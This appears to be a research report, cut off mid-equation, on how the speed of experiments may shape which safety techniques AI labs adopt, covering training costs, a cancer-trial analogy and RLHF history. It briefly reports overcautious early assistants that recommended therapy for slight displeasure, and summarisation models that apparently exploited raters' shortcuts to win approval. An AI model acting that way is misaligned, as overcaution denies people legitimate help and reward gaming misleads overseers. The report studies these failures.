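# How Iteration Speed Shapes Which Safety Techniques AI Labs Adopt

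## What does one safety experiment cost at each stage of building a model?

Large language models are the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn to write by predicting text, and they learn to act as assistants through further training afterwards. The companies that build the most capable ones, which the field calls labs, use a range of safety techniques to keep their models from deceiving people, helping with attacks or ignoring instructions. Researchers have proposed many more of these techniques than labs have adopted. (Adoption means use in a model that a lab deploys; a lab can publish research on a technique for years without adopting it.)

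Why AI labs adopt some safety techniques and not others is an open question. Effectiveness is the obvious explanation, and price, customer demand and regulation are others. Another hypothesis is that speed matters. A team can try, measure and change some techniques within days, while others require training the whole model again. Labs may therefore adopt the faster techniques even where a slower one would work better. How plausible this is depends first on how large the difference in speed is, which depends on the stage of building a model at which each technique is applied.

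### From raw text to a deployed assistant

Building a model starts with choosing text. Models often train on 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and labs gather ten to twenty times more than they use, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). A safety team can remove dangerous or misleading material from the text or add helpful material. The edit itself can be quick. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text about AI affects how a model later behaves, and used a blocklist to remove such text, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. But a team can't learn what an edit has done until a model has trained on the edited text.

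That training is called pretraining, and it is the first and longest stage. It adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, so that the model predicts each next token in the text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet answer questions. A safety team could change the data, the order of the material or the training objective. Any of these changes means rerunning pretraining and every later stage, which takes months for a leading model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, the standard Nvidia AI chip of the time, for 90 to 165 days.

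Many labs now end pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stage that uses the same method on selected, higher-quality data. Tice and colleagues used 500 billion tokens for ordinary pretraining and then 50 billion for midtraining. A team that wants to add documents about good behaviour can add them during midtraining. It can then start from the model saved at the end of the main run and repeat only midtraining, which is about a tenth of the work.

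Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on examples of the responses its makers want. Safety teams write or select some of these examples, such as refusals of dangerous requests or honest answers to leading questions. Changing the examples means running SFT again, which takes hours for a small model, and then repeating any later stages.

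Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers. In mathematics or programming, software can often check the answer directly. A safety team can change the comparisons, the instructions to the graders or the tasks at this stage. The time this takes varies enormously. Lambert reports that one reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 chips.

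A lab can also add protection without changing the model. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless, and a monitor reads what an AI agent writes and does. A team that changes its classifier retrains only the classifier and can test it on stored conversations straight away. Once in use, though, a classifier or monitor takes extra computing every time it runs. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University in November, Lambert (2026) said that OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring its models' written reasoning at about 20% of the computing being monitored.

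### The iteration loop and what it uses up

Safety teams at all of these stages repeat the same cycle. They change the technique, train or run the model with it, measure the result and decide what to change next. Each round is called an iteration loop, and iteration speed is the number of rounds a team can complete in a given time and budget. Each round uses computing power, calendar time and human labour, and risks spoiling something expensive.

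Computing is the easiest of these to count, and a safety team has to get its share from a common pool. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports an estimate by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that safety work took about 6% of its computing for AI research and development during one week of July 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That sum covers far more than research, so 6% of it would overstate what safety teams had.

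Labs spend only a minority of their research computing budgets on the final training runs that produce their products. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models that were never released. Labs are therefore used to paying for experiments, including pretraining experiments, before they commit to a big run. A safety team that wants to test a technique applied early in training is competing for computing within an existing programme of experiments, against people who want to make the model more capable.

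Extra money helps less with calendar time. If each run takes 90 to 165 days, a team working without a break, with a GPT-4.5-sized cluster to itself, would finish two to four rounds a year. A team whose rounds take a day can correct a mistake the next day.

Post-training's cost advantage partly reverses when labour is counted. A keyword filter over pretraining text may need only a few engineers, while post-training needs a large amount of human judgement. The three-stage recipe of 2022 used roughly 10,000 written examples and 100,000 comparisons, according to Lambert's March summary. By 2024, an open recipe used about a million of each. Prices have also risen. Labs' data budgets will pass $10 billion in 2026, and a single good software-engineering task for reinforcement learning can cost a five-figure sum, according to Xu Chao, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese press account of a discussion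 among analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis. A lab can reuse such tasks and comparisons across many runs, so this cost is highest in the first round.

The risk of spoiling a run is the least visible drawback of an experiment and possibly the one that matters most inside a lab. Post-training experiments can't damage the pretraining run, because the lab saves the base model's parameters as a file when pretraining ends. Every post-training experiment starts from a copy of that file, and if the experiment goes badly, the team deletes the copy and starts again from the original. A hundred experiments can share one pretraining run this way.

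Labs rely heavily on post-training. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months drew its gains from post-training alone. Anthropic's record looks similar. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, while their scores on the company's capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. The near-equal loss means that almost all the improvement came from later training, though it does not prove that the three shared a base model.

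A change to pretraining has no such protection. If a filter removes too much biology, every model the lab builds on that base will be weaker at biology, perhaps for a year or more, and the lab may find out only after it has paid for the run. The people in charge of pretraining have good reason to ask for strong evidence before they let anyone alter the data, but slow iteration makes that evidence hard to produce.

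The results of safety experiments are also harder to measure, because safety has no metric as well established as loss. Pretraining teams can watch the loss fall during a run, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A full test of an early safety change also requires running the later stages of training. Tice and colleagues could question their base models directly, using a prompt that cast the model as an AI assistant, but to find out whether the effects would last, they first had to put all four variants through identical post-training.

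If P, M, S and R are the costs of one pass through pretraining, midtraining, SFT and reinforcement learning, a full test of a change to the pretraining data costs P + M + S + R. A change to the SFT examples costs S + R, and a change to the reinforcement learning alone costs R. How far techniques applied early in training lag behind those applied later depends on how P compares with M, S and R.

### The gap in 2022, and on a small model today

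The best-documented figures are dated. They come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants. The paper reports computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second. Pretraining GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter base model, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same model took 4.9, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took 60.

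One pretraining run used as much computing as about 60 RLHF runs or 740 SFT runs. By the rule above (GPT-3 had no separate midtraining), a full test of a pretraining change would have taken 3,640 + 4.9 + 60, or about 3,705 units, against 65 for a change to the SFT examples, a ratio of 57 to 1. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the cost of making a model better aligned with its users' wishes was "modest relative to pretraining". *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cautions that the figures cover only training computing, not the cost of collecting human labels.

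A recent academic study by Tice and colleagues shows a similar gap on a model small enough for outsiders to train. Each of its 6.9-billion-parameter base models took about 20,000 H100-hours to train, or $30,000 to $60,000 at the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for renting an H100. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) covered about 4 billion tokens, against 550 billion for the two earlier stages. The rough prices below for one round assume that every token takes about the same compute to process, and they leave out a short final stage of preference training.

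| Where the team makes its change | Tokens to run again | H100-hours | Rental cost | Time on one eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 554 billion | 20,100 | $30,000–60,000 | 105 days |
| Midtraining data | 54 billion | 2,000 | $3,000–6,000 | 10 days |
| SFT examples | 4 billion | 145 | $220–440 | 18 hours |

Midtraining (the middle row) uses the same kind of data and the same objective as pretraining but costs a tenth as much. Tice and colleagues argue that developers can refine their method during midtraining on an existing base model, without full retraining.

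Many university groups can't afford even $30,000 a round, and this affects what they study. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied how bad behaviour spreads from narrow training data. They fine-tuned real models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, training only a small set of added parameters. To vary the pretraining data, they used a smaller model, the size of GPT-2 small from 2019, and trained it on artificial sequences.

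Training a frontier model costs far more. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of chip count, duration and price imply that GPT-4.5 took between 86 million and 396 million H100-hours to train, at a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. The plausible range is narrower, since all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Even the low end would pay for more than 4,000 runs of the size that Tice and colleagues used.

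Some newer models need less compute. Radar Digital reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, and backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays Anthropic's clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. A reply on the same page points out that the wording allows for the largest models to have used more. To convert operations to dollars, Denain and Wu divide by the chip's peak speed times the fraction of that speed a run achieves, convert seconds to hours, and multiply by the hourly price. At 35% of an H100's peak speed and $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 80 million chip-hours, or a little over a month on 100,000 chips, and cost about $160 million. The iteration loop for frontier models may therefore be getting shorter, but no safety team can expect its own run at that price.

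### Late training is no longer cheap

Ratios like those of 2022 lasted for about two years. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that until recently most language models took 100 times more computing in pretraining than in post-training, and gives $200 million and $2 million for GPT-4.5 as an illustration. Around September 2024, labs learned how to get large, steady gains from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and they moved computing to it. SemiAnalysis estimates, which Lambert showed in his November talk, put pretraining at 67% of the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2024, and post-training at 5%. For the last quarter of 2026, the estimates are 7% and 55%.

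Shares of total spending do not show how much one experiment costs, since labs might be running more reinforcement learning experiments, larger ones, or both. But individual runs have clearly grown. Models now practise on long tasks, and other models often have to grade their attempts. According to figures Lambert cites from Microsoft AI, a typical attempt at an instruction-following problem took 2 minutes, while a typical software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 exchanges with the computer. More chips let a lab run more attempts at the same time but do not shorten each attempt.

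Lambert concludes that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible", much as pretraining looked at the start of 2023. He worries mainly about researchers outside the big labs, who could once reproduce a whole post-training recipe and soon may not be able to. Inside a lab, the growth of post-training affects scheduling. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 was modest in size because scaling up post-training takes a lot of trial and error, which costs more on bigger models, and OpenAI had neither the time nor the spare computing power for it.

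In the rule above, R has grown until it rivals P. If we use the SemiAnalysis shares as a very crude estimate of the cost of a single pass, a full test of a pretraining change would have cost 14 times as much as a full test of a post-training change in early 2024, and 1.1 times as much in late 2026. The gap closes because post-training experiments have become expensive. Pretraining experiments have not become cheaper, because a team that edits the pretraining data still has to pay for all the reinforcement learning that follows before it knows what users will get.

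A team can still get an answer within days by training a nearly finished model on a few thousand more examples or giving it a short burst of reinforcement learning. It can also still change a classifier without retraining the model. But slow experiments now extend further into post-training. Under a recipe that spread in 2026, a lab fine-tunes one shared model, trains several specialists from it with reinforcement learning, and then trains a single final model to imitate them all. A safety team that changes the shared model has to wait for every specialist to be trained.

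Pretraining also remains important. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Labs keep producing better base models, and each one is an opportunity to change what goes into it. But safety teams now meet resistance in reinforcement learning too. A lab will not want to spoil a month-long run, so the people running it have the same reasons for caution that pretraining teams have always had.

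## Why would the speed of experiments decide what gets adopted?

Some safety techniques are much quicker to test than others, but labs could in principle wait for the slow ones. The case for thinking that they don't wait is an argument about how techniques improve and how labs choose between them:

1. Safety techniques improve through repeated trials.
2. Quick techniques get more trials than slow ones before a release.
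3. Labs adopt what their tests show to be working by the release deadline.
4. Labs therefore adopt quick techniques, even where a slower one would have been better.

### Objections to each step

Repeated trials help with some techniques. A team whose classifier misses certain dangerous requests can add examples of them and train it again. But a team learns far more from some trials than from others. It may learn less from fifty small changes to the graders' instructions than from one experiment that settles whether removing a subject from the training data removes the model's ability in that subject. Some techniques also need little tuning. If a data filter works roughly as intended at the first attempt, a team that can test it only twice a year loses little.

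Teams can often test a slow technique with a proxy experiment, which is a smaller or shorter experiment that predicts the result of the full one. A lab could train thousands of small models for the price of one frontier model, so slow techniques may not get fewer trials. This objection is serious for anything that small models show clearly, such as whether a filter has removed a body of knowledge. It is weaker for behaviour that appears only in very capable models.

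Deadlines may matter less than the argument implies, because labs release models repeatedly and a technique that misses one release can go into a later one. The wait can be long for a change to pretraining, since a lab may build several products on one base model. Organisations also adopt many things without good evidence. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983) describes how the number of CAT scanners in the United States rose from 6 in 1973 to 1,471 in 1980. Each cost over half a million dollars, and the congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded that they had spread without detailed proof of safety or effectiveness. Some hospitals may have bought one for the prestige. If labs behave like those hospitals, a shortage of trials won't stop them from adopting a slow technique that looks impressive.

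The three premises also don't establish the conclusion unless quick and slow techniques compete for something scarce, such as staff, computing or managers' attention. Otherwise a lab can use both, for example by filtering its pretraining data and still using human feedback later. "Better" is also ambiguous. The quick technique may be better at release because it has had more work. The loss, if there is one, is that nobody finds out how good the slow technique would have become with the same amount of work.

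### An illustrative calculation

The example below uses made-up numbers to illustrate how many quick rounds it takes to make up for one slow round.

If each round of work removes a fixed share, r, of the remaining failures, then (1 − r)ⁿ of the original failures are left after n rounds. A quick method that removes 3% per round and gets 50 rounds a year leaves 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%. A slow method that removes 40% per round but gets only two rounds a year leaves 0.6², or 36%. The quick method removes more failures over the year, although it removes far fewer per round. With three rounds the slow method also leaves 22%, and with four it leaves 13%. Pretraining runs of GPT-4.5's size also get two to four rounds a year, so any of these results is possible.

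One slow round in this example achieves as much as about 17 quick ones, so the quick method wins only if a team can complete more than 17 quick rounds in the time or budget of one slow round. If computing were the only constraint and every change needed a full test, then based on the cost ratios between early and late changes, the quick method would have won in 2022 (57 to 1), narrowly lost in early 2024 (roughly 14 to 1) and would lose heavily now (roughly 1.1 to 1). But short post-training runs still give partial answers, so quick methods keep more of their advantage than the current ratio implies.

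The assumption of steady progress favours the quick method, because in practice a team usually fixes the easy failures first. If the quick method stops making progress after 30 rounds, it leaves 40% of the failures, more than the 36% that the slow method leaves after two rounds. Using both may work better than either alone. If the two methods work independently, together they leave 22% of 36%, or about 8% of the failures.

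The calculation so far assumes that tests reveal every failure that matters. If half of those failures never show up in tests, the quick method leaves that half untouched, because it improves only what its tests measure. Which method does better then depends on whether the slow method fixes the hidden failures.

| Share of all failures that remain | Quick, 50 rounds | Slow, 2 rounds | Slow, 3 rounds | Slow, 4 rounds |
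|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal every failure | 22% | 36% | 22% | 13% |
| Half are hidden, and neither method reaches them | 61% | 68% | 61% | 56% |
| Half are hidden, and only the slow method reaches them | 61% | 36% | 22% | 13% |

If neither method reaches the hidden failures, the ranking stays the same and both methods look worse. If the slow method does reach them, it wins with two rounds. Data filtering could do this, for example, if a model that never learned a dangerous fact can't reveal it in response to any prompt, even one nobody thought to test. The quick method would then beat two slow rounds only if its tests revealed at least 82% of the failures that matter.

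The lab would not see any of this. After a year, its tests would show 22% of the measured failures remaining under the quick method and 36% under two rounds of the slow one, whichever row of the table was true. A quick method can also do harm that its tests miss. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where "a treatment may improve a surrogate while harming the clinical outcome". A surrogate is an early or easy measurement that stands in for the result that matters. If each quick round increased the hidden failures by 1%, 93% of all failures would remain after 50 rounds, while the tests still showed 22%.

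### What is studied, what is deployed and what is crowded out

Iteration speed might determine which safety techniques researchers study, which ones labs deploy, or whether techniques that are quick to test take resources away from better ones. People often conflate these three claims, but any of them could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Showing that speed decides what researchers study would require comparing the papers, staff and computing devoted to quick and slow techniques that looked equally promising at the start. Some of the evidence is easy to see from outside the labs. For example, some university groups can't afford pretraining experiments. But paper counts leave out labs' unpublished work.

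Deployment is harder to study, because outsiders depend on what labs choose to disclose, mostly in the reports that accompany new models. The strongest evidence that speed affects adoption would be a technique that labs took up after its iteration loop became shorter while its effectiveness stayed the same. Labs deploying a quick technique before a slow one is much weaker evidence, since the quick one may also have been cheaper, better or more useful to customers.

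Crowding out is the hardest of the three to establish. One would need to show that the slower technique was more effective, that the quick one used staff or computing power the slower one needed, and that the lab would otherwise have used them for the slower one. Records of budgets, staff transfers and cancelled projects could show this, but labs rarely publish them. Quick experiments might even help slow techniques, because a team that finds a persistent failure during post-training has a reason to ask for a change to the pretraining data.

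### Evidence from cancer research

The best evidence that waiting time affects what people study comes from medicine. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examined whether drug companies neglect treatments that take a long time to test. Before the US Food and Drug Administration approves a cancer drug, the company usually has to show that the drug prolongs survival, so trials take longer when patients live longer. For example, of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, a private company funded the one for cancer that had spread, which took 3 years, while the government's National Cancer Institute funded the one for cancer that had not spread, which took 18 years.

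Patents make long trials especially unattractive to drug companies. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies file before trials begin, so a 3-year trial leaves up to 17 years of protected sales, while an 18-year trial leaves at most 2. The public also gains from having a drug sooner, but it keeps benefiting after the patent expires. Delay therefore reduces the company's reward faster than the public benefit, and the gap is wider if managers are impatient.

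Budish and colleagues divided cancers into 201 groups by type and stage and matched survival records to clinical trials from 1973 to 2011. Each ten-percentage-point increase in a group's five-year survival rate went with 8.7% fewer trials. Cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, with a survival rate of about 10%, had nearly 12,000 trials, while those that had not spread, with a rate of about 70%, had just over 6,000. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

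These figures might only mean that early cancers offer fewer scientific opportunities, or that patients with advanced cancer are more willing to pay for drugs. To test this, Budish and colleagues studied leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA accepts blood-cell counts and related measures as surrogate endpoints instead of survival. These blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and among them, higher survival was not associated with fewer trials. Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as the rest, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are simply easier to study. The comparison is imperfect because companies also used surrogates for other cancers. In a sample of 39 drug approvals, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, as did 53% of the others.

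Preferring quick projects can be sensible because early results are valuable, so the paper also compares publicly and privately funded trials. Each ten-point rise in survival was associated with 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private trials. Companies seem to avoid slow research more than public funders do, although about half of the trials had no reported funder. All six drugs the FDA had approved to prevent cancer relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

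Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer waits, worth $89 billion (95% confidence interval $7 billion to $172 billion). The total also includes the ordinary benefit of finishing research sooner, so it does not measure how short-sighted companies are.

*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a later study of cancer trials, presents its data as contradicting the result from Budish and colleagues. Companies mainly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and survival is high for most of these. The two findings are probably compatible, because these cancers are also very common, and Budish and colleagues' result became stronger when they adjusted for the number of patients. It also held when they compared different stages of the same cancer.

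AI labs don't have patents running out while they experiment, but they may well share the drug companies' impatience, given how hard they compete to release models. A drug company also can't sell a drug until its trial succeeds, while a lab can release a model without waiting for a slow safety experiment. A drug trial is usually a single long test of a finished product. The companies in the study were avoiding a delay, whereas the argument about AI is mainly that more rounds of experiments make a technique better.

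The surrogates for blood cancers were also unusually good. Doctors and regulators broadly agreed that they tracked survival, and patients' survival did improve. Budish and colleagues warn that invalid surrogates could attract more research without helping patients. Quick tests of AI safety have no comparable record of validation. Technology companies have a similar problem with their products. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes how they use experiments of about seven days to predict effects that take much longer to appear.

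Even with those limits, the cancer study supports the claim that the wait for results affects what researchers study. It shows that people who fund research for profit can shift their effort away from slower work because of the wait alone, even when that work would be valuable. It doesn't show which treatments doctors later used, and its evidence of crowding out is only indirect.

The closest established idea about adoption is trialability, Rogers's term for how far people can try an innovation on a small scale before they commit to it. He proposed, "in spite of the lack of strong evidence", that trialable innovations spread faster. He also noted that trialability matters more to early adopters, who can't learn from others' experience, and leading labs are often in that position. Later research gives the idea only weak support. *Innovation attributes and managers' decisions about the adoption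 of innovations in organizations* (Vagnani and Volpe, 2017) combined 165 studies and found a correlation of 0.11 between trialability and adoption, the lowest of the five attributes it examined. The correlation was 0.39 for advantage over the alternatives and 0.36 for compatibility with what an organisation already does. Most of the studies concerned technologies that organisations buy from others, such as business software. Trying a product before buying it is different from improving a technique over fifty rounds, but the results are still a reason not to assume that ease of testing matters more than effectiveness.

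### Rival explanations

A lab might favour the same techniques for reasons unrelated to how fast it can test them. It would want some of them anyway because they make the product more useful, and it might avoid others because they impose a large safety tax, meaning a loss of capability, money or time. Managers may also prefer changes that they can undo. If the safety staff work alongside the post-training team and other people control pretraining, safety work will tend to happen in post-training. Finally, labs may choose some techniques because the evidence for them is stronger.

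All of these can lead labs to adopt late, quick techniques first, as the speed hypothesis predicts, but their other predictions differ.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the speed hypothesis does not |
|---|---|
| Commercial value | Labs adopt slow techniques that improve the product and neglect quick ones that don't |
| Safety tax | Among equally quick techniques, labs choose those that cost the least capability or money |
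| Reversibility | Labs accept slow techniques that they can undo and resist quick ones that they can't |
| Division between teams | Labs with similar technology and costs adopt different techniques, and a reorganisation changes what they adopt |
| Strength of evidence | Labs adopt a slow technique after a convincing result, even if its iteration loop is as long as before |

It is difficult to tell whether labs care about speed or reversibility, because post-training has usually offered both. Long reinforcement learning runs now separate the two, since they are slow but a lab can still undo them. If labs freely let safety teams alter these runs, that would suggest they care about reversibility. If labs protect these runs as much as pretraining, speed and cost are better explanations. Monitoring provides a similar test for the safety tax. A team can change a monitor quickly, but running it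 takes substantial extra computing (about 20% in OpenAI's case), which a lab that cared only about the safety tax would be reluctant to accept.

Strength of evidence is only partly a competing explanation, since a team that completes more rounds of experiments also collects more evidence. Evidence from outside the lab helps distinguish the two explanations. If a lab adopts a slow technique because a university or a competitor has shown that it works, the speed of the lab's own experiments can't have been decisive. The speed hypothesis is much more plausible if the lab ignores a strong outside result for years and then acts once it can run its own experiments quickly.

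## Did human feedback become standard because it was quick to change?

Speed and revenue could each explain why labs widely adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2022, RLHF was far cheaper to run than pretraining, which fits the speed hypothesis. But it also made models much more useful to paying customers, so a lab that cared only about revenue would have adopted it too. RLHF's developers published how they ran it and often gave their reasons, which helps to separate the two explanations.

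### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a worker picks the best one. People often find this easier than writing an ideal answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons.

The team then trains a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score, r(x, y). The scores should predict the workers' choices. Most teams use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that works like chess ratings. It puts the probability that a worker prefers answer a to answer b at σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. If a is the answer the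 worker preferred, the loss for that pair is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

The loss is small if the reward model scored the preferred answer much higher, and large if it got the order wrong. Training minimises the average loss over all the comparisons.

In the last step, the language model answers a new set of prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the average, over prompts and answers, of:

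r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the same model gave it before this step began. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. The reward model has learned only from certain kinds of answers, so without the penalty, the model in training could drift far enough to find answers that score well but that people would dislike. OpenAI also mixed in pretraining text during this step, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

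Collecting comparisons is the slow step in RLHF because it depends on people. Fitting the reward model is quick. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its 175-billion-parameter assistant, partly to save computing. Reinforcement learning takes the most computing of the three steps. Some rounds of RLHF are much faster than others because a team can change the weight of the KL penalty (β), the mix of prompts or the reward model's training without collecting new comparisons.

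### From video games to language models

The reward model reduced the need for slow human judgement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Such programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying people to score all of it would have cost too much. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per comparison. A reward model trained on their choices scored everything else. People judged less than 1% of what the programs did, and each experiment with real contractors took 30 minutes to five hours of their time. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a formula.

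That work aimed to make human oversight practical by reducing the human time it required. It involved no pretraining, so RLHF did not begin as a quick substitute for changing the pretraining data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) then applied the method to language models. Changing a model's style took only 5,000 comparisons. Summarising took 60,000, and the resulting models copied whole sentences from the original text. Workers liked these summaries, but the team suspected that the models were exploiting the workers' reliance on simple rules of thumb.

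OpenAI researchers explained why they avoided pretraining when they tested a simpler technique for getting GPT-3 to answer sensitive questions in line with a chosen set of values. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) wrote that different applications need different behaviour, and that training a model "from scratch for each application's desirable behavior is not scalable". They added that it would be hard to find enough text to train a whole model if all of it had to reflect the desired behaviour. These reasons, the cost of training many versions and the supply of data, are not quite the same as iteration speed, although the first depends on pretraining being expensive.

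PALMS used supervised fine-tuning on only 80 questions and answers, with answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy covered broad topics such as history and science, and ten targeted subjects the model had handled badly. Human raters found that the tuned models matched the intended values better, and automatic toxicity scores fell, most for the largest model. Most of the 40 test questions had no close match in the training set. Fine-tuning on 100 well-written passages from books and Wikipedia reduced toxicity less, so the content of the 80 answers mattered as well as their quality. Most capability scores stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

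Solaiman and Dennison designed PALMS as a repeating cycle but completed only one round of improvement, so its success came from a first attempt that took few resources and owed little to fast iteration. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), an outside study of value conflicts in GPT-3, agreed that retraining was an inefficient way to realign a model's values, but described PALMS's reliance on people as demanding in labour, time and money.

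### InstructGPT and Anthropic's weekly updates

InstructGPT showed how much RLHF could do for customers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Since small models are much cheaper to run, this was a strong commercial argument for RLHF. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred the tuned one 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers.

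The safety gains were more mixed. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no fewer without that request, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxicity. It showed no improvement on tests of social bias. These results reflect OpenAI's choice to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and the model usually followed instructions even when that could lead to harm.

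InstructGPT also made little use of fast iteration. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a team can repeatedly collect comparisons on its latest model and retrain, but most of their comparisons came from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

Anthropic made much more use of fast updates. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers compare answers from a 52-billion-parameter model. They added these comparisons to their data, trained new reward models and new assistants on the enlarged set, and gave the new assistants to the crowdworkers. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks.

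Bai and colleagues made the updates because reward models become unreliable as answers improve. To show this, they split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained assistants against one reward model and checked them with the other. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Each weekly assistant produced better answers for people to compare, which made the next reward model reliable over a wider range.

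Bai and colleagues also tested whether the updates improved the assistant, or whether it had simply had more data. They trained two assistants with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons of answers from the earliest model, while the other used an even mix from the earliest model, an intermediate method and the weekly assistants. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. This is good evidence for the first premise of the speed argument, that techniques improve through repeated trials, though a third of the mix came from the intermediate method and the crowdworkers had probably improved as the project went on.

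But all 22,000 comparisons from the weekly phase were about helpfulness, and none came from red-teaming, in which workers try to provoke harmful answers. So Anthropic's fastest feedback loop was directly improving only the product's usefulness.

The team used a quick fix for a problem with harmlessness training and postponed a slower one. Some early assistants overreacted to any remotely sensitive question, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. One cause was that red-teaming workers had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the assistant learned what to avoid but not how to respond skilfully to a harmful request. Having workers pick the best answer would have addressed this, but the team left that data collection for future work. It instead trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which partly solved the problem. This is a small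 example of what the speed hypothesis predicts, although it happened within one project and the team said the slower fix would be better.

A lab can also test late techniques on full-size models, an advantage the same paper illustrates. RLHF made Anthropic's small models worse at many standard tasks but generally improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues warned that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions. A lab that had tested only small models might have rejected RLHF as too damaging. This risk arises more often with techniques applied during pretraining, because few teams can afford to test them on anything but small models.

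### Removing the remaining slow steps

Reinforcement learning was still awkward. It needed several models at once, it could become unstable, and the model had to keep writing new answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip it. For any reward r, the model that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

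Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is impractical to calculate, but rearranging the equation gives the reward in terms of the model:

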